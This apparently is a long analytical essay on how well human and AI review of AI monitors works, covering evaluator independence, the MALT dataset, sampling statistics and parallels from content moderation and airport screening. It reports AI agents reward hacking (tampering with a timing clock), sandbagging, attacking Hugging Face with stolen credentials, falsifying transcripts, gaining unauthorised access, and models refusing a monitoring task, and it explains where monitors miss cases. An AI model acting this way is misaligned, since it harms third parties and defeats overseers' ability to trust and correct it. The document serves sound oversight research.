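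Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month programme in which six Apollo staff work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

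Both companies have used wider powers over publication than the Anthropic terms suggest. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

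### Whether these evaluators are independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under an accountant's standard of independence, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

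METR is more independent than an accounting firm in one respect, because Anthropic does not pay it, while public companies pay their own auditors even under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the law requires those companies to be audited, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. US law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's protocols address the same concern with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

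Money is a bigger problem with some other evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. American auditors may buy a client's products in the ordinary course of business, but the rules bar most closer business relationships, and a joint investment on this scale would be hard to fit within those rules. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

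Other critics want evaluators to have more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the OpenAI evaluators have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

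These two criticisms conflict, because evaluators can't learn how a company works without spending time with its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting that closeness. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Outsiders would also need access inside the company to check whether its monitors cover all the places where it uses a model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework from the auditing institute AVERI that MINT Research describes in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), likewise links credible audits to deep access.

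Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it is an embedded evaluator and sells a monitoring product called Watcher. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Her company also has an interest, as it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. SR 11-7 provides more independent support. In it, US bank regulators, who did not sell evaluations, also concluded that a validator needs detailed knowledge of a model to challenge it effectively.

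In an audit of a monitor, access to the right cases may matter more than access to people, because evaluators who see only the review queue can't find what the monitor missed. METR plans to sample records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and look for bad behaviour that existing monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

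## What is known about human review of AI monitors in use

Few companies publish anything about how well their monitors work. In its 2026 study of offline monitoring, GovAI knew of only two that had, OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators such as METR have also published results. Each result depends on labels marking which transcripts are bad, so a monitor's score means little unless readers know how the bad transcripts were found and who judged them bad.

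### Misconduct that employees report

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. It raised no alerts of the highest severity on real conversations. OpenAI reserves that level for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor raised moderate alerts on about 1,000 conversations, and these alerts went to members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team.

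Those 1,000 alerts can't show how precise the monitor is on ordinary work, because many came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. They can't show its sensitivity either, because the teams were reviewing cases the monitor had already flagged.

OpenAI's evidence for its monitor's sensitivity is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported through internal channels. It also flagged incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice. For testing the monitor, these reports have an advantage over a review queue, because an employee who notices an agent misbehaving and reports it before seeing any alert is not copying the monitor's judgment.

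GovAI objects that the result means little if employees catch only obvious cases. Suppose again that the monitor in the running example catches all 100 obvious bad transcripts but only 40 of the 100 subtle ones. If employees report 20 incidents, all obvious, the monitor will have flagged every one, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 70%.

A more sophisticated calculation would give the same wrong answer. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Applied to misconduct, the formula is

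estimated bad transcripts = (bad transcripts the monitor flagged × incidents employees reported) / incidents found both ways

With these numbers, the estimate is 140 × 20 / 20 = 140, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. But the formula assumes that employees are as likely to report a transcript the monitor missed as one it caught, which is not true here.

Even if the reported incidents were typical, having only 20 would leave some doubt about how often the monitor misses bad transcripts. A monitor that missed 14% of bad transcripts would still flag all 20 about 5% of the time.

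### Transcripts with a known answer

OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. Because the company already knows these transcripts are bad, nobody has to label them, so reviewers' past mistakes and deference to the monitor can't affect this part of the answer key.

The people who write the attacks still decide what the test covers. If the same team writes the attacks and the monitor's instructions, both will leave out any misconduct the team has not thought of. A team that read "unauthorised" as "explicitly forbidden" would be unlikely to write an attack in which an agent used a password nobody had forbidden it to use.

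Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but GovAI also criticises it for not publishing how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks, the filters let 72 of those through, and reviewers escalate 54. The published 90% flag rate would be accurate, but reviewers would have escalated only 54% of the attacks.

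GovAI therefore recommends that companies report

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble likely real ones, because the second and third figures are informative only if the attacks are realistic. OpenAI has already published part of the first figure, saying that it monitors more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

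The third figure would test the reviewers, because the attack transcripts in their queue are seeded cases, which have known answers and are placed there as a test. But a reviewer who upheld every flag without reading anything would escalate 100% of the attacks. To distinguish good judgement from deference to the monitor, the company would also have to seed the queue with harmless transcripts that the monitor had flagged and count how many the reviewers dismissed.

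### How METR built an answer key

METR had been using monitors in its own evaluations without a reliable way to measure how well they worked. In October 2025 it released a dataset for measuring this, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), with 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Most of its labels concern reward hacking, in which an agent breaks or exploits the rules of a task to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it could.

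METR looked for reward hacking in existing transcripts by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automatic classification by AI models. A person then reviewed every suspected case before it entered the dataset. This produced 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking.

Most of the sandbagging examples are artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, then had another model remove mentions of those instructions from Claude's written reasoning.

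| Transcripts | Number | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| With a labelled behaviour | 1,676 | METR staff and contractors |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | METR staff and contractors |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | None |

METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the last row are wrong, so the searches would have missed problems in about 490 transcripts. That would be nearly five times the number of reward hacks the searches found. Many of the 490 may involve milder behaviour, such as giving up early, which MALT also labels.

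METR tested monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed. Treating the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts as benign could have inflated the measured false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor catches 87% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Among the unreviewed transcripts, it would correctly flag about 430 of the 490 bad ones and wrongly flag about 390 benign ones. An audit that treated all of them as benign would count both groups as false alarms and report a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5%.

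Each monitor gave every transcript a score from 0 to 10. METR summarised the results with the AUROC, the chance that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random benign one, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5. The highest AUROCs were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign transcripts, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its researchers could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation.

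### Which steps could favour the monitors

The automatic classification is the step most likely to inflate an AI monitor's score. When an AI model helps choose which transcripts people review, the key will contain too many of the cases that AI models recognise easily. Human review removes the classifier's false alarms but can't add the cases it missed. If half of the reward hacks in a key came from a classifier, and the monitor under test recognised all of those but only 74% of the others, its overall score would be 87%. The effect in MALT depends on how many of the 103 examples METR found this way.

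Keyword searches have a similar effect, because an agent that writes about cheating is easy for a monitor to catch. Unusual scores are a better starting point because they depend on what the agent achieved, not what it wrote. They can lead people to a transcript that looks innocent, but they will miss reward hacks that produced ordinary scores.

METR found, by other means, a few obvious reward hacks that its monitors had missed. In one, an agent asked to speed up a program had tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with any timers. A reviewer who read this explanation before the transcript would have had a specific but false reason to pass it.

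The sandbagging score is harder to apply to real cases. METR warns that its artificial examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a single transcript. The main tests also left out transcripts with other kinds of misbehaviour, so monitors only had to distinguish reward hacking or sandbagging from benign work. METR reports results for a harder version of the task separately.

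Other choices made the test fairer, or even worked against the monitors. METR gave every monitor the same instructions and didn't revise them to improve the results, so it hadn't tuned the monitors to reproduce the labels. METR thinks this may be why the Claude-based monitors did poorly. The sensitivity estimates are also imprecise because the test included only 103 reward hacks. With that sample, a measured sensitivity of 87% is compatible with a true value from about 79% to 92%.

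### Newer models and 50,000 false alarms

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but kept METR's prompt to make the results comparable.

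The rerun used the judgments of METR's reviewers as its answer key, so it inherited any mistakes they had made. This becomes a bigger problem as monitors improve, because errors in an old answer key will account for a larger share of their disagreements with it. METR also published about two-thirds of MALT in 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on it.

A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate raises 50,000 false alarms for every million benign transcripts. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The next table shows how few of the flags would be correct even if the monitor caught every bad transcript.

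| Bad transcripts per million | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

OpenAI can't be sending alerts to people at anything close to the 5% false-positive rate used on MALT. Even if it had monitored only 10 million sessions and all 1,000 moderate alerts had been false, the rate would be 0.01%, which is 500 times lower. A monitor with a rate that low has to leave many more suspicious transcripts unflagged, so it will usually catch fewer bad ones. The sensitivities measured on MALT are therefore a poor guide to what reaches a reviewer at OpenAI.

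MALT is also too small to test a monitor at such a strict threshold. A monitor that flagged none of the 1,014 confirmed benign transcripts could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million. Measuring a rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of benign transcripts, and people would have to check enough of them to be sure they were benign.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are unsuitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion is probably right for common misbehaviour but not for rare misbehaviour. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches every bad one and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 5.095% of all transcripts. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct figure of 0.1% if the team knows the false-positive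 rate is exactly 5%. If the team believes the rate is 4.5%, the estimate is 0.6%, about six times the true figure. If it believes the rate is 5.5%, the estimate is below zero.

### When AI reads the evidence for the investigators

Human reviewers may also depend on AI to understand the cases they are judging. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

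The investigators found this work difficult to check. Short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without their context, and the AI's reports were long, hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain.

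GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent didn't clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the unauthorised message board the agents were using to plan the attack. Semafor quotes a team member who "semi-jokingly" called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

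The second opinion did not correct the first because both came from the same model and shared its bias. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

The investigators' own reading did not fully solve this problem, because the analysis agents chose many of the extracts the investigators read. A person can confirm that an extract is genuine and still not know what the analysis agents left out. Auditing a monitor from its review queue has the same difficulty. The transcripts were also not completely reliable. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them, though METR found these changes obvious and saw no sign of larger ones.

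METR had a better way to check whether it had the right transcripts. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check worked because the message board was a separate record and the investigators chose the sample without relying on the analysis agents' findings. It could show whether transcripts were missing, but not whether the AI had understood the ones it read.

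Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An AI search had helped to identify which transcripts to scan, and it missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Relabelling the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed this incident, because they did not include it.

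Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but weak evidence of sensitivity, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four were also alike, since all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that could detect one would probably detect the others.

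### What it means when a monitor finds nothing

Companies also use the absence of alerts as evidence that their models are safe. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. In several later claims, it then treats the lack of detected misbehaviour as a sign that the risk is low.

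This reasoning is sound if the monitoring is sensitive enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly and seriously misbehaving. If monitoring would detect this 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.6%. If monitoring would detect it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 5%. An audit that overstated the monitor's sensitivity would therefore make a company much too confident, even if nobody misjudged any particular alert.

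Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models and tests its monitors. METR assessed the report's argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

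Jurkovic and colleagues describe this review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The review assesses the company's account of its monitoring and does not independently measure how many bad transcripts the monitors miss. They also worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had suggested that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

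### Who labels and who audits

OpenAI has named the teams that review its monitor's alerts, and METR has said that its staff and contractors reviewed the MALT transcripts. But none of the figures above is reported with the share of audit labels that came from people who also rule on the monitor's flags or whose rulings helped to tune it. That share would show how circular an audit is, and GovAI's five recommendations would not require companies to publish it.

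Outsiders can't compare two companies' results without knowing what the reviewers saw before they judged. In the running example, the monitor appeared to catch 45% of bad transcripts when reviewers couldn't see its verdicts, and 79% when they copied half of them. The same team could produce either result depending on what it saw, so naming the team that supplied the labels would not be enough to explain the difference.

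Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer. Their moderators decide whether posts break the rules, quality checkers grade samples of those decisions, and the decisions also help train the software that detects bad posts. Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) describes the grading at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, based on interviews with a dozen current and former workers. Each week, Facebook selected 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions. A quality checker employed by the same contractor judged them again, and Facebook staff rechecked some of the checker's decisions. This process gave the moderator an accuracy score, with a target of 95%.

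This arrangement separated the roles better than asking moderators to grade themselves, and the final recheck brought in people from outside the contractor. But the score still measured agreement between the moderator and the checker. One worker complained to Newton that if both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct. Such a shared mistake could also train the detection software to accept similar posts, unless someone at Facebook happened to recheck the decision.

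The checkers also faced pressure. A former checker told Newton that moderators had threatened him over his decisions, because a low score could cost them their jobs. Reviewers of AI transcripts may face much milder pressure, but they could also find it awkward to tell nearby colleagues that their rulings were wrong. Newton's interviews can't show how often pressure changed a checker's verdict. High accuracy scores couldn't show this either, because a checker who gave in would have raised the moderator's score.

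## Ways of dividing the work and what each costs

In the running example, reviewers have to judge the 434 flagged transcripts whether or not anyone audits the monitor, which takes about 109 hours at 15 minutes each. An audit adds to that, mainly because somebody has to read transcripts that the monitor passed. Reading all 9,566 of them would take almost 2,400 hours, so most teams will settle for a sample.

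The table compares six arrangements. Reusing the rulings from the queue takes no extra work. In every other arrangement, people label the 434 flagged transcripts and a random 1,000 unflagged ones before they see the monitor's verdicts.

| Arrangement | Does the answer key depend on the monitor? | Does its verdict sway the labels? | Do reviewers judge their own work? | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
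| Reuse the rulings from the queue | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Same people give fresh blind labels | Much less | Much less | Yes | 359 |
| Same people label first, then see the verdict | Much less | Only the second answer | Yes | About 300 |
| Roles rotate within the team | Much less | Much less | Less | 359, plus handovers |
| A separate panel labels | Much less | Hardly | Only their colleagues' work | 359, plus training |
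| An outsider draws the sample and holds seeded cases | Much less | Much less | Yes, but without control of the test | 359, plus seeded cases and a fee |

### What each arrangement fixes

Rulings from the queue are good enough for some purposes, such as noticing change. If reviewers usually dismiss two-thirds of flags and suddenly dismiss nine-tenths, something has probably changed in the monitor or the agents. But scoring the monitor against these rulings always gives a sensitivity of 100%, because the queue contains only cases the monitor flagged. The reviewers had also seen each flag before they ruled on it.

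Fresh blind labels remove most of the statistical and psychological conflict. The team hides the flag, the score and the monitor's comments, shuffles flagged and unflagged transcripts together, and waits long enough for reviewers to forget their old rulings. The reviewers still have a stake in the result, but they can't easily act on it if they don't know which label would make the monitor look good. Honest mistakes are harder to remove, because a reviewer who misread a transcript the first time may well misread it again, just as the FBI's fingerprint examiners sometimes repeated their mistakes.

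Staged disclosure, in which reviewers label first and then see the monitor's verdict, saves some labelling because nobody has to read the 434 flagged transcripts twice. It adds 250 hours for the unflagged transcripts and 48 hours for the second answers, at two minutes each. However, urgent cases wait in a queue with more than twice as many unflagged ones. Reviewers may also take less care over a first answer that has no immediate consequences.

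Under rotation, some reviewers take a turn at auditing while the others work through the queue. If the auditors label only transcripts that arrived after they left the queue, they don't have to contradict their own recent rulings. But the monitor may have been trained on their older rulings. The auditors will also soon return to the queue and be audited by their colleagues, which could make them careful or lenient. The evidence on rotation among accountants doesn't show which. Rotation also doesn't correct a misreading that the whole team shares.

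A separate panel has no earlier rulings to defend, though its members still work for a company that would like its monitor to pass the audit. Training three panellists would add 120 hours if each needs a week. If the review team trains them, they will probably learn to accept the 50 cases in which an agent used a password it had found in a file. If they read only the company's written rule, they might mark those cases as bad, and someone with authority over the rule would then have to settle the dispute.

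An outsider can draw the sample and leave the labeling to the company's own reviewers, so this arrangement adds fairly little work to any of the blind ones. It stops the monitor's developers from choosing an easy week, tuning the monitor on the test cases or dropping awkward transcripts afterwards. In the Gujarat trial, taking the choice of auditor away from the factories served a similar purpose. The outsider needs a complete list of what the agents did, because a random sample will never include a deployment that the company left off the list.

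### What 250 hours of reading can establish

A random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts should contain about six bad ones. If perfect reviewers found exactly six, the team would estimate that the monitor missed 57 in total and that its sensitivity, the share of bad transcripts it catches, is 71%. That is very close to the true 70%, but even after 250 hours of review, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 87% because the reviewers found so few bad transcripts.

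Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why rare cases make sensitivity so expensive to measure. If ε is the share of cases that are bad, G is the monitor's true sensitivity and w is the standard error the team will accept, the number of randomly drawn cases it must label is roughly

N = G(1 − G) / (w²ε)

If the monitor's sensitivity is 70% and 2% of transcripts are bad (ε = 0.02), measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points (a standard error of about 2.6 points) takes about 16,000 labels, or 4,000 hours. The formula for overall accuracy is similar but doesn't include ε, so about 50 labels would measure it equally precisely.

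A team can do better by using the monitor's scores to choose which transcripts to read. If the monitor ranks transcripts sensibly, most of the bad ones it misses will have scores just below the threshold. Suppose that 54 of the 60 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. The team could label 500 of those 1,000 and 500 of the other 8,566 unflagged transcripts. To correct for the uneven sampling, it would count each bad transcript from the higher-scoring group as 2 and each bad one from the lower-scoring group as about 17.

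For each audit, the next table shows the range that would contain 95% of the estimates if the team repeated the audit many times with perfect reviewers.

| Where the 60 misses are | 1,000 labels at random | 500 near the threshold, 500 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 54 near the threshold, 6 elsewhere | 57–88% | 61–77% |
| 6 near the threshold, 54 elsewhere | 57–88% | 53–96% |

When the monitor's scores are informative, spending the same 250 hours mostly on transcripts near the threshold gives a range about half as wide. When the scores are unrelated to which unflagged transcripts are bad, sampling near the threshold makes the estimate less reliable. The estimate is still right on average, but only because the team also read some low-scoring transcripts. If it had read only those near the threshold, it could not have found a case like the tampered clock in METR's tests, which the monitor scored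 0 out of 10.

Even in the favourable case, a single audit leaves some doubt. The 500 low-scoring transcripts will most likely contain no bad ones, but there could still be about 50 among all 8,566, in which case the monitor's sensitivity would be 57%.

Researchers have found similar gains on real data. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of its talks with firms. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of sampling at random, cut the standard deviation of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined bands with score-based sampling to estimate overall error rates on six datasets. In one test on images of handwritten digits, this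 cut the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. In a test on breast cancer data, sampling by a poorly chosen score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the bands corrected this. Marchant and Rubinstein's method avoids the choice of score by labelling in batches and using each batch to decide which items to sample next.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that whoever supplies the labels is always right, but the blind reviewers in the running example make mistakes. In a random 1,000 unflagged transcripts, they would correctly mark about five as bad and wrongly mark about ten, so most of the monitor's apparent misses would be false. An expert could catch these errors by rereading every transcript the reviewers marked as bad. Across the whole audit, there would be about 130 of these, 115 flagged and 15 unflagged, and rereading them would take only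 33 hours. If the expert made no mistakes, the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity would average 70%, which is the correct value. This works only if the reviewers overlook bad transcripts at the same rate among flagged and unflagged ones.

### Why rare cases are easier to miss

That condition may well fail, because people overlook rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

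Only about 0.6% of the unflagged transcripts are bad. If reviewers caught 80% of the bad transcripts that the monitor flagged but only 50% of those it missed, the monitor's estimated sensitivity would be 79%, even after the expert had removed every false mark.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people remained about as good at telling them from other things, but became much less willing to report one. This shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. Still, it seems unwise to tell auditors after each unflagged transcript that they were right to pass it.

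Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to put items in it that they would earlier have left out. Reviewing a transcript involves both searching and categorizing, because a reviewer has to find the line where the agent deleted a file and then decide whether deleting it was acceptable. Auditors of unflagged transcripts might therefore overlook hidden misconduct and also condemn borderline behaviour. Overlooking misconduct would make the monitor look better than it is, while condemning borderline behaviour would make it look worse.

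Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts helps with blinding and also gives reviewers a higher share of bad transcripts than they would see among unflagged ones alone. About 10% of the combined 1,434 transcripts are bad, compared with 0.6% of the unflagged ones. A team can raise the share further by adding seeded bad cases.

### Seeded cases at airports

Airports have long used seeded cases. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener suspects a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. European rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the fictional threats.

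Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared 1.2 million of these tests at one European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats also did better on the real items, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But the scores overstated that skill, because screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats.

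In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images containing fictional threats and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. Screeners may learn to recognise the fakes, and reviewers could likewise learn to recognise seeded transcripts if their style differs from the rest. Inserting one bad action into a real transcript is probably safer than writing a whole transcript, provided that the later steps still make sense.

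Another difficulty is giving each reviewer enough tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a rough but usable ranking of individuals, as long as the tests were hard enough. At this airport, about 3% of bags contained a fictional threat, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. Reviewing that many transcripts at 15 minutes each would take one person more than 20 weeks of full-time work. A review team would have to seed a larger share of its transcripts or give up on ranking individuals. It could still measure its overall catch rate by sharing 100 seeded cases among its members. Reviewing them would take 25 hours, and an estimated catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Writing good cases would probably take much longer than reviewing them.

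Seeding also seems to help people find rare targets, but only targets like the seeded ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T or an O among similar shapes, and added trials that always contained a target. When all the added targets were Ts, the students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the same held with the letters reversed. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often. Reviewers who often see seeded cases of disabled tests may look for disabled tests and miss a stolen password.

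Other evidence on whether seeding reduces misses is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In the breast screening study, adding known cases did no better than having two people read each image. For an audit, seeded cases are more useful for measuring how much reviewers miss than for reducing misses.

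Even a set that includes harmless transcripts as well as bad ones can't show how many bad transcripts the agents produce, or whether the monitor would catch kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to write. It also can't show that the team has understood a rule correctly, because the answer to each case is only its author's reading of the rule. An outside author helps with this last problem. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported the United Kingdom's national scheme for over 20 years. It creates the fictional threats and, for the regulator, checks the images that other companies make with them.

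### People write the criteria and AI applies them

In all six arrangements, people read whole transcripts and give a verdict. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Laura Dietz, proposes instead that people decide what matters and an AI model checks for it in as many outputs as necessary. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains the reason for dividing the work this way. People asked to correct an AI's verdicts tend to accept them, while people who must give a long answer a single score without help find the task exhausting and score inconsistently.

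In the *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* prototype, an expert reads anonymised outputs in random order, highlights important passages and writes notes about them. The AI turns each note into a precise question, called a nugget, but never suggests nuggets of its own. The expert edits the nugget, marks it as something an output must have, should have or should avoid, and can then preview which outputs it would match. For coding agents, a nugget to avoid might be "Did the agent use a password that the user had not given it?"

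To write that question, the team would have had to notice the password cases and decide what its rule meant. The expert also forms a view before seeing any AI verdict, and the AI can check unflagged transcripts as easily as flagged ones. But nobody gets an alert about misconduct that no nugget describes. If the matching model resembles the monitor, it may miss the same evidence. Experts who wrote the criteria still have a stake in how well those criteria seem to work.

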